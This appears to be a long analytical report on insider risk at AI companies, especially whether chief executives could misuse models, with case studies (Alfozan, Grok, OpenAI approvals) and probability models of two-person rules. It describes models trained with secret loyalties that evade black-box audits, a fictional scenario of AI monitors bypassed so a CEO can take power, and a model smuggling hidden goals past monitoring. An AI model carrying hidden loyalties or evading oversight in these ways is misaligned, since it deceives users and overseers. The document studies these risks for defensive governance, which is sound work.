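The central principle in that study is compartmentalization, or dividing information, people and systems so that few individuals know the whole. At the highest levels, it could extend to restricting researchers' travel and communication. This protects well against a careless or disloyal employee, but someone has to see across the compartments to run the company, usually senior leaders. Banerjee and Aarne note the same problem on a smaller scale: splitting up the teams that build data filters concentrates power in the few researchers who understand the complete system. Stricter compartments also leave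 fewer people able to notice what a leader is doing.

### What the known cases look like

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, is close to the insider that security staff usually have in mind. When the US Justice Department announced the charges, it alleged that he had taken more than 500 confidential files while secretly working to enrich himself and two companies based in China. A program that looks for unusual copying has a fair chance of catching someone who copies that many files.

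The October 2026 case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, is less typical because executives were the alleged targets. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a conference room television. Prosecutors say the room was used to discuss sensitive research, new products and dealings with governments. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room several times, though he had no authority to enter it. On October 5 they allegedly showed him entering and checking behind the television. Later that day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

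Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool about buildings, meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that he used the tool for about a month, until September 16. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse had asked how to build, install and conceal a recorder. OpenAI coordinated his dismissal with federal investigators and reportedly fired him on October 9, the day of his arrest.

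FBI director Kash Patel said the alleged aim was to capture communications about the company's "super intelligence technology," according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. NDTV reports that Alfozan often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new AI company in Saudi Arabia, but the authorities haven't publicly established that any government directed him or received a recording. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with attempting to intercept conversations, not to steal a model, and is presumed innocent.

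If the allegations are true, the case is a good argument for an insider-risk program that protects leaders from their staff. It also shows that such a program depends on spotting behavior that doesn't fit a person's job. Alfozan's presence near the executive conference room stood out because he had no business there, and his alleged searches for executives' whereabouts look suspicious for an engineer. An executive has ordinary reasons to be in that room and to look up where colleagues are. The recorder behind the television would have been suspicious whoever put it there, so physical evidence of this kind can implicate people of any rank. But a leader would not need a hidden device to misuse a model.

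No leader of a frontier AI company is known to have faced a comparable charge. Leaders may rarely do such things, or they may rarely get caught, and prosecution records don't show which. Either way, people who design insider-risk programs from past cases will learn mostly about employees.

### The argument that leaders are the greater danger

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument for turning attention to leaders in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse to cooperate has always limited what a leader can do. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy could do much of these people's work without being able or willing to refuse.

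In 2025 many employees of AI companies could use helpful-only models. Companies will restrict that access as models become more dangerous, and fewer human researchers will need it as AI takes over research. Both changes leave a smaller group in control. Forethought then argues that the restrictions may not apply to a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use by claiming that monitoring slows her down or creates legal liability. With that access, she could have AI systems train the next generation of models to be secretly loyal to her, and nobody else at the company would have to know.

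Davidson and his co-authors conclude that "the most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives," and that security must protect against even the most senior of them. Much of their argument rests on the effects of ordinary good security. If a company cuts the number of people who can use a dangerous model from 500 to 20, it makes theft less likely but also removes 480 people who might have noticed misuse. The weakest step in the argument is that an executive would demand unmonitored access. Forethought says leaders could do this because of their power over their companies, but reports no case of it.

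Banerjee and Aarne also think executives deserve particular scrutiny, partly because they can override controls and influence reviews. Another reason they give is that if AI suddenly became far more capable, perhaps by improving itself, executives might face unprecedented pressure or opportunity to subvert it before governance caught up. A chief executive could then use the company's models to run influence campaigns, or deploy AI agents that served her personal interests.

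Banerjee and Aarne's general description of insiders shows how easily leaders can be overlooked. In their summary of threats, the typical insider is motivated by ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign government, and has only his own access and expertise to use. A chief executive who wanted to keep control of her company's technology might have none of those motives, and she could call on everyone else's access and expertise. Banerjee and Aarne discuss executives separately, in the same paragraph, because the profile doesn't fit them.

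They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. Those cases are good evidence that senior people sometimes deceive outsiders for years while a company's internal checks fail. They are weaker evidence about access controls, because the wrongdoing consisted mainly of false claims about products and finances, and at Theranos it didn't require anyone to get around a two-party rule.

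The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, October 2025) is a fictional scenario in which a chief executive uses a supposed insider-threat investigation to gain more access to his company's systems. It is set in 2027 at a company called OpenBrain, whose chief executive fears that the government will take the company away from him. AI systems do most of the research, and other AI systems monitor them. The company built the monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily to catch misbehaving models. The chief executive already has many administrative permissions and a helpful-only model that keeps no logs. To get the remaining permissions, he tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is secretly investigating insider threats. They have reason to believe him because the company has just discovered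 Chinese spies.

Insider investigations have to be kept quiet, because a suspect who hears about one could destroy evidence. This is reasonable when the suspect is an engineer, but it also gives a leader a respectable reason to tell subordinates not to ask questions. Kastner acknowledges that a more mature company might have applied least privilege to its chief executive and required more than one person's authorization. His plot therefore needs a company without these controls, and outsiders can't check whether real companies have them.

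It also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably inspect those goals afterwards. One company must have a commanding lead, and its chief executive must want power enough to take the risk. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator, assuming AI systems don't take over first. These are personal guesses, as the tenfold spread suggests, but even 2% would be a large risk for companies to leave out of their security planning.

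In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Kwon and colleagues list an AI company executive, alongside hostile states, among those a secretly loyal model might serve. They also cite xAI's Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended, and there is no evidence in it that Musk asked for it, but it shows that a model can favor a company's owner in ways users don't expect.

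Kwon and colleagues want developers to adopt "zero-trust" rules for access to the training process, including for executives. A zero-trust system verifies every request afresh, whatever the person's position or location, so leaders' accounts would at least get no special treatment. Leaders' access also matters for longer than other employees' access, because leaders would probably be among the last people at an AI company to lose their jobs to AI.

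### Who is more likely to do harm, and how much

One factual objection is that the engineers who train models are better placed to tamper with them than the people who run the company. Banerjee and Aarne make this point themselves, right after their warning about executives. Junior researchers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and their actions attract less attention. Someone might well ask why a chief executive who hadn't written code for years was opening a training dataset at midnight, but that would be normal for a junior researcher.

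That was probably true when people did nearly all the research. It is less persuasive if AI systems do it, because a leader then no longer needs technical skill, only a system that will follow her instructions. She could also order a subordinate to act for her, though the subordinate might not comply. Her visibility protects the company only if the people who see her acting strangely are willing to tell someone other than her.

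The number of people also favors a focus on staff. Suppose that 1,000 engineers and five leaders at a company could misuse a dangerous model, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. If the controls let engineers succeed 10% of the time and leaders 80% of the time, the expected number of successful attacks each year is

- 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.01 for engineers, and
- 5 × 0.0001 × 0.8 = 0.0004 for leaders.

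Engineers would then succeed 25 times as often, and leaders would be the greater danger only if a leader's success did more than 25 times as much harm. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is over how much more harm a leader could do. If the harm is theft of the weights, a focus on staff makes sense, because a stolen copy is about as dangerous whoever took it. Forethought is concerned with secret loyalties in models that governments and armies go on to use. A leader could do far more with such a loyalty than an engineer could, and could protect it from discovery for years.

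As a company gets better at controlling its staff, total risk falls, but leaders also account for a larger share of what remains. If tighter controls cut engineers' success rate from 10% to 1% and did nothing about leaders, engineers would succeed only 2.5 times as often as leaders.

Another reply is that foreign states are more likely attackers than anyone inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems and call insiders only "moderately likely" to. They base the ranking on motives, budgets and past operations such as Triton, malware that targeted industrial control systems. This is an informed judgment, not a measurement, but few people would dispute that China's intelligence services have tried harder to get into American AI companies than chief executives have tried to corrupt their own models.

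This conflicts with Forethought less than it seems to. Banerjee and Aarne ranked attackers across every kind of attack on AI integrity, from crude sabotage upwards, while Forethought asked who could use a secretly loyal model to take power in a country. Forethought also lists foreign hackers among the threats. The categories overlap too, because states recruit insiders, and a two-party rule on a leader's account stops both the leader and a state hacker who has taken over the account. The ranking is therefore more useful for deciding where a company should spend its money than for deciding whether its leaders should follow the rules.

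A third factual dispute concerns deterrence. Leaders could lose fortunes in company shares, their public reputations and, if prosecutors can prove a crime, their freedom. Ding and Alfozan allegedly had offers or ventures waiting elsewhere, but a founder already owns a large part of the most valuable thing she could steal. Banerjee and Aarne agree that severe legal consequences deter insiders to some extent. But the law is less certain for people who misuse access they legitimately hold, and the threat of prison won't deter someone who doesn't expect to be found out.

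AI Futures Project suggests another deterrent. A chief executive who trains a model to be loyal to him can't inspect its goals either. A model that serves him would look much the same as one that is using him until it can do without him, so he would have to be unreasonably confident in his own engineering to trust it. In the LessWrong comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader added that such a model would need to be able to smuggle hidden goals past the company's monitoring, and could do this for any goals, including its own. This would deter a prudent leader, but the worry is about an imprudent one. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive gradually talks himself into the plan in conversation with a model that never refuses him.

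### How soon a leader's access could become dangerous

People who worry about leaders concede much of the argument about timing. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its main risk factors depended on AI far more advanced than anything then available, and that two also required governments or armies to rely on AI. Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult because of the technical work it took. Banerjee and Aarne also consider current models incapable of scheming on someone's behalf.

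Parts of the 2025 concession soon became outdated. Forethought considered cyber offense one of the abilities that could help someone seize power, and OpenAI has since rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity. A coup would also require political judgment, control of people or weapons, and an advantage over everyone else's AI, and Astra's rating is not evidence of any of these.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models of three sizes, each trained to favor a particular person or group in limited circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models rarely identified the loyalty, though they did better when they knew whom to suspect. Monitoring the training data reliably found the planted examples. So a person can now train a simple loyalty into a model, but a well-run company may catch the traces unless that person controls the monitoring.

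Readers of Kastner's scenario on LessWrong disagreed about how capable a model would have to be before its loyalty mattered. One sceptic doubted that discreet favors from an AI, such as slightly biased social media feeds and bad advice to rivals, could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, say, from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. He compared the AI to TikTok, which he didn't think had ever been able to put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power. One commenter replied that the AI would be a collective of millions, so it wouldn't need to be vastly better than people at politics. Kastner added that it would know what every important person wanted and could coordinate its influence over them all, and that a chief executive starts with power and prestige that a stranger lacks.

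The sceptic then changed part of his view. He had thought that the AI in the scenario was only somewhat better than people at politics, but another reader pointed out that its designers had made it wildly superhuman. He put the plan's chance of success above one half for an AI of that kind, but stayed doubtful about anything weaker. The two sides' remaining disagreement was about how much political skill AI will have, and when.

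Whether leaders' accounts need controls in 2026 doesn't depend on the answer to that question. The coup scenarios require future AI, but a leader could already misuse a helpful-only model in smaller ways, for example by having it break into a rival's systems or search employees' messages for the source of a leak. The argument that today's models can't deliver a seizure of power is a good reply to Forethought's worst case, but it doesn't address these smaller misuses.

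Controls may also be easier to introduce early. Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, and that leaders have good reason to accept them while none of them knows who might otherwise benefit. A chief executive who agrees today to have her access logged gives up very little, but she might be less willing once the logs covered a system that could make her the most powerful person in the country. One reason to wait is that many of the proposed measures could, as Forethought admits, slow work or create legal risk. A company that adopts clumsy rules too early may also abandon them before they are needed.

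### What an insider-risk program is for

The last disagreement is about purpose, so better evidence won't resolve it. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann defended the company's security program by speaking of "protecting our technology, data, and people," which is the normal job of corporate security. Security analysts work for management, which decides what counts as a threat to the company. Forethought also wants security to protect the public from the people who run the company. A leader who secretly made the company's models loyal to herself might make its technology more valuable without losing any data or harming any staff.

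Leaders also have a legitimate say in how their products behave. Banerjee and Aarne observe that news organizations and social media companies already enforce their owners' preferences through editorial rules, and that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred. An insider-risk analyst therefore can't treat every instruction from the chief executive about a model's political answers as an attack. It is more useful to distinguish open influence from secret influence. Kwon and colleagues think markets, public scrutiny and governance may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company announces in its published rules for a model. They think a hidden loyalty is designed to escape all three.

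One could argue that an insider-risk program is the wrong tool to use against leaders, even if they are dangerous. The analysts' careers depend on the people they would be investigating, and the program's secrecy can work to a leader's advantage, as it does in Kastner's story. On this view, the program's staff should keep catching thieves while someone outside the company watches its leaders. Forethought's recommendations partly fit this view, since they combine strong internal security with outside auditors and government oversight.

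Still, a program could monitor leaders' requests to AI systems without changing its purpose much. A chief executive who had AI systems do her tampering would have to tell them what to do, probably in plain language. A program that already reads employees' requests to internal models, as OpenAI or its investigators evidently could in Alfozan's case, could read hers too if her account were on the same system. The company wouldn't have to decide whether executives are more dangerous than engineers. Acting on an alert would be harder, because an analyst would have to conclude that the head of the company might be working against it, and then tell someone who didn't report to her.

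## Would a two-person rule hold when the chief executive is the one asking?

A two-person rule would hold against a chief executive only if the people she asked could safely refuse and their refusals reached someone above her. Otherwise she could keep asking until somebody agreed, and the log would show a properly approved request. Accountants have long dealt with the same weakness in financial controls, and their standards describe it more exactly than the AI developers' security documents do.

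### What auditors assume about the people in charge

Auditors use the term "management override of controls" for leaders getting past their own company's checks, personally or through subordinates. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules for auditors in many countries, addresses this risk in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. The standard describes the risk as varying from company to company but "present in all entities," and requires auditors to respond to it however low they judge it to be. The IAASB also warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, because managers can often override the controls that stop employees from committing it.

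An auditor who finds that a company's controls work well can usually do less checking of her own, but she must still check whether managers have overridden them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2401* requires auditors to select particular accounting entries and examine the evidence behind them, even when the controls over such entries are effective. *Achilles' heel*, Morrow's article on preventing fraud, explains that the managers who design the controls can also bypass them. It tells the story of an audit committee chair who can't understand how earnings came to be overstated when management and the auditors had both approved the controls.

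Auditors therefore check the transactions as well as the approvals. They test journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, and ask whether unusual deals had a genuine business purpose. They also compare managers' earlier estimates with what happened, to see whether the errors all favor the managers. The PCAOB's warning signs in journal entries include an author who doesn't normally make them, a seldom-used account, and an end-of-period date with little explanation. The IAASB wants some of the tests to be unpredictable, and suggests checking managers' answers against those of other people, such as in-house lawyers and staff at different levels. If auditors suspect senior managers, they must tell the directors who oversee those managers.

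The same method could work for model weights. An auditor could search a year of a model's access records for an approval by someone who rarely gives one, a permission that lasted a single night, or a one-word reason. She would also need evidence that the log was complete, as the IAASB requires for journal entries, because she couldn't spot a suspicious entry that was missing. But a model is harder to audit than money, because copying it leaves the original in place, while taking money from an account lowers the balance. Both standards also concern financial statements, so a company's auditors could comply with them fully without asking who had opened a model.

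The IAASB notes that in small companies, requiring the boss to authorize everything can make up for weak controls elsewhere and reduce fraud by employees, but that it is easier for management to override controls when one person dominates it. Similarly, a founder who insisted on approving all access to the weights would probably make theft by engineers less likely but her own misuse harder to prevent.

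### Twenty people who can approve

Suppose that 20 people at a company are eligible to give the second approval for a copy of the weights, and the chief executive wants a copy she shouldn't have. Each of them would refuse her 90% of the time, and each decides independently. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

If a chief executive needs approval from just one of 20 people, and each would independently refuse her 90% of the time, all 20 would refuse only 12% of the time. By her seventh request, she is more likely than not to have found someone who approves.

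Now suppose that each person who refuses also reports the request to someone outside her chain of command 20% of the time, and that a report ends the attempt. Each request has three possible outcomes: the person agrees (10%), refuses and reports it (0.9 × 0.2 = 18%), or refuses and keeps quiet (72%). A quiet refusal only sends her on to the next person, so the result depends on whether an agreement comes before a report. The chance of that is

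0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.18) ≈ 0.36.

The formula leaves out the chance that the chief executive runs out of people to ask, which is tiny with 20 approvers. The table includes that chance and varies the assumptions.

| Eligible approvers | Approvals she needs | Share of refusers who report | Chance that she succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | None | 88% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 66% |
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | None | 41% |
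| 5 | 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 20 | 2 | None | 61% |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 13% |

These figures all depend on invented refusal rates, but the comparisons are informative. Cutting the number of approvers from 20 to 5 halves the chief executive's chances if nobody reports, but makes much less difference if a fifth of refusers report. Requiring a second approval from her staff protects little on its own but a lot when combined with reporting. Companies that describe their controls usually say how many approvals they require but rarely what happens after a refusal, which matters at least as much in these calculations.

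The calculation also assumes that a report would stop the chief executive. Whoever receives it must have the power to overrule her, and the person reporting needs some confidence of keeping their job, which may depend on legal protection.

### Why her subordinates don't decide independently

A lack of independence among approvers doesn't in itself help the chief executive. If all 20 approvers always made the same decision and refused 90% of the time, her chance of success would be 10% no matter how many she asked. A company would come close to this if its staff firmly agreed on what no leader may ask for.

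The approvers all answer to the chief executive, who influences their pay and promotion and can give all of them the same false reason, for example that a government agency needs the model tonight and that the matter is confidential. Suppose she can keep asking until someone agrees or reports her. If her explanation cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 50%, and only 5% of the people who still refuse report her, her chance of success rises to about 95%.

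The chief executive can also choose whom to ask first. An engineer who took the same request to one approver after another would soon attract attention, but a chief executive talks to people all day, and she probably knows who finds it hard to refuse her. If none of those people are eligible to approve the request, she may be able to make one of them eligible. Banerjee and Aarne's point that executives can often override security controls also applies to the choice of approvers.

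The best-known example of a leader asking one subordinate after another until someone complies comes from politics. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The order then passed to Robert Bork, the solicitor general, who dismissed Cox the same evening. But the refusals were public, and the outcry led to the appointment of a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

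A willing approver also makes the misuse harder to find afterwards. The PCAOB warns that people acting together can give an auditor false evidence that a control has been working, or all give the same misleading explanation. The approver has a reason to support the leader's story, because she approved the request and would share the blame.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

No public case shows a chief executive trying to get past a two-person rule on model weights. The closest episodes involve a chatbot's instructions, safety approvals and social media posts, but they do show how staff behave when a leader wants something, or when they think he does.

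In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk "was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company reversed the change after users pointed it out, which they could do because xAI let them read the prompt.

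If Babuschkin's account is right, an employee made the change to protect the leader's reputation, and the leader hadn't asked for it. A second approval might have stopped the change, unless the second person also thought it would help.

A more serious incident followed on May 14, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company promised to publish its prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and add checks so that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review."

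xAI didn't name the person responsible. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), an employee made the change, and Grok was echoing views that Musk had shared. That similarity made people suspicious, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change. When a *Rolling Stone* writer asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern." The reply isn't evidence either, but its logic is sound. Musk could have asked for the change openly, and a reviewer could have approved it. xAI would then have had no grounds for calling it unauthorized.

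xAI's promise also leaves the usual doubt about scope, since "xAI employees" may or may not include the founder. In July 2025 a congressional task force asked xAI which checks it had actually put in place after May, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

Musk has also sought changes in public. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation." Musk said he would "fix that by morning," and Grok's answer then became "low fertility rates," one of his regular concerns, according to WUSF (2025). The *New York Times* tested the pattern more widely by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the changes favored conservative positions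 and sometimes directly followed Musk's complaints.

xAI may have reviewed every one of these changes, and an owner is entitled to decide how his product answers political questions. But if a review took place, it didn't prevent what he wanted, and a review by his own employees would be an unlikely place for him to meet resistance. The technology resisted him more. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes. A leader who can get any instruction approved may still find that the instruction doesn't have the effect he intended.

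Grok 4, released that month, looked up Musk's views without any known instruction to do so. In *Grok*, Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, it searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict before replying. Willison (2025) later quoted xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the company's claim that the searches have stopped.

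According to xAI, nobody requested that Grok consult Musk's views, so there was no request for a second person to refuse. Reviewers could have read the whole prompt without finding an instruction to do so. Users discovered the behavior because Grok displayed its searches, and it could have continued for much longer if those searches had been hidden.

### Approvals that nobody gave

At OpenAI, the dispute is about whether Sam Altman told colleagues that approvals or exemptions existed when they didn't. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, drawn from her book *The Optimist*, Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked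 for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions.

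OpenAI rejects Toner's account. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not why the old board dismissed Altman in November 2023. That conclusion doesn't settle whether Altman's statements about the approvals were accurate. Toner voted to remove Altman and left the board when he returned, so she isn't a neutral witness. Altman may also have been mistaken about which approvals had come through, which is easy at a company releasing products so quickly.

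If Hagey's account is correct, Altman's word would have been enough in both cases if nobody had checked it. A software control can prevent this by keeping a model locked until the approver enters her own approval, so that a colleague's assurance that "legal is fine with it" doesn't count. The access systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe have this advantage over a safety board whose decisions are passed on by word of mouth. The protection is weaker for decisions that involve judgment, such as whether a model needs a review at all.

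Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder, director and chief scientist of OpenAI, and his testimony gives some idea of how hard it is to report a chief executive. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against the company, he said he had sent a memo criticizing Altman's conduct to the independent directors but not to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. An engineer with a complaint about access to the weights would have less standing than Sutskever did and probably no direct way to reach the directors.

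### Orders and personal access at Twitter and Reddit

In February 2023, when Musk was Twitter's chief executive, he became unhappy that his Super Bowl post had drawn far fewer views than President Biden's, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. It reported that his cousin James Musk summoned engineers in the middle of the night, and that about 80 people worked on the problem and changed the ranking system to multiply the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the report bogus.

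If Platformer was right, many people knew about the request and at least one of them told a journalist, but the change went ahead anyway. The reports became public only afterward, and nobody who received them had authority over Musk, who also owned the company. Days earlier, Platformer had reported that he fired an engineer who suggested that his audience was shrinking because the public was losing interest in him. Such a firing would have given the other engineers good reason to think refusing was riskier than they had assumed.

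Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, needed no one's cooperation to alter users' comments. In November 2016 he admitted that he had edited comments in a forum for supporters of Donald Trump so that insults aimed at him appeared to be aimed at the forum's moderators. He said the change had lasted about an hour and that Reddit's community team was angry with him. He apologized and kept his job.

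Huffman, a co-founder, had the technical skill and access to change the site's data himself. A two-person rule enforced by the database would probably have stopped him, since he seems to have acted on impulse and might have reconsidered if he had to explain the change to a colleague. Such a rule may work better against a leader's impulsive actions than against planned ones.

### Refusals that held

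These episodes probably make staff look more compliant than they are. If an engineer privately refuses a chief executive's request and the chief executive drops it, nobody else may ever hear of it, but if the engineer complies, users can see the changed product. No refusal of a leader's request for model access has become public at a frontier AI company. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but in that case the leaders accepted a warning about a product.

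The clearest example of a refusal that held comes from WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud. Other employees there did what a superior asked. Members of the accounting staff objected to making false entries for the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, and two of them considered resigning, but they made the entries. One of them, Betty Vinson, later went to prison for it.

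Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began examining the same accounts in the spring of 2002. Sullivan asked her to postpone this until later in the year. She refused and took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee. Within about two weeks, the board had dismissed Sullivan and the company had disclosed $3.8 billion in improperly recorded expenses. Like the accounting staff, Cooper worked under Sullivan, but she had a recognized route to directors who could dismiss him. She could also refuse him by continuing to do her job, which was to find improper entries, whereas the accountants' job was to make the entries.

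A refusal can also hold because the leader doesn't ask someone else. According to the report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, President Trump told White House counsel Don McGahn in June 2017 to have Mueller removed. McGahn decided he would resign rather than set off what he feared would be another Saturday Night Massacre, like that of October 1973. Trump has denied giving the order. Mueller stayed in his post, although nothing had prevented Trump from asking someone else. Everyone involved knew how the Nixon episode had ended, so a second round of refusals would have hurt the president as well as the people refusing.

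## What outside the executive chain could bind a leader?

Boards, laws, outside evaluators, technical locks and the models themselves could each help bind a leader, but none of them is publicly known to pass all four tests of scope, override, amendment and verification. The board bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have real power over a chief executive, though neither is known to use it to control access to models. Laws protect some employees who might report a leader. Outside evaluators now work inside both companies, mostly to study how the models behave. Technical locks could stop a leader most directly, if someone she doesn't command installs them and keeps them in place.

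### Boards and the people who elect them

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. That is more power than the word "oversight" in the Preparedness Framework suggests. The committee has this power under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it reorganized in October 2025 into a for-profit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Under the same terms, the committee belongs to the foundation, and the committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board. Altman was a member when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 but left it that September.

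The power to halt a release doesn't affect a leader who uses an unreleased model internally. But the committee also oversees security practices, so it could probably require that executives' requests for access come to it first. Nobody has reported that it does. Altman can't overrule the committee, and OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so he couldn't abolish it without the attorney general knowing.

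The committee is weakest on verification. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations, and directors who rely on leaders for information are badly placed to check those leaders' own conduct. According to Hagey, Toner discovered the missing GPT-4 approvals only because she asked for the paperwork.

OpenAI's history also shows that a board's legal power may be worth little without support. On November 17, 2023, the board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had told the staff little except that he had not been consistently candid. Directors could more easily defend a dismissal to angry employees if they had a log entry showing a private copy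 of the weights, so directors who want to use their power need records they can read.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the chief executive indirectly. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Trustees with that majority could replace directors who refused to discipline a chief executive. Anthropic has published nothing that lets the trustees instruct security staff or demand logs themselves. Their best option is to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which would help if the report's section on weight security covered executives' access.

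The trust is easier to amend. Its 2023 terms include a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and the failsafe is a sensible precaution in case it goes badly. A chief executive couldn't use the failsafe alone, but he could try to persuade investors to use it. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may change who those investors are.

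At some companies a founder chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each, so a director who tried to restrict his access to a model would need his vote to keep her seat. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could lose his job for misusing a model, but Brin, who returned to work on Google's AI models after the launch of ChatGPT, would be much harder to discipline. Elon Musk has a similar hold over SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026. A board committee at these companies might have a charter that covers everyone, but it could not enforce it against a founder who was prepared to replace the committee's members.

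### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties." A chief executive is an internal party, so the rule covers leaders without naming them. However, the law lets the company decide who is authorized and sets no minimum level of protection.

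SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own published framework and bars it from making materially false statements about its compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote in that framework that the chief executive needs a second approval to open the weights, a private exemption would break California law. The fine would be trivial for either company, though a public case would be serious. California has shown that it is willing to sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." That suit is about runaway models, and nothing in the report suggests that it concerns executives' access.

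The law's reporting requirement would rarely help. A company must tell the state about critical safety incidents, but unauthorized access to the weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a founder's private copy that had hurt nobody would not qualify.

SB 53's whistleblower rules require large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, so an engineer's complaint about the chief executive wouldn't automatically reach him. The rules don't specify who should investigate him.

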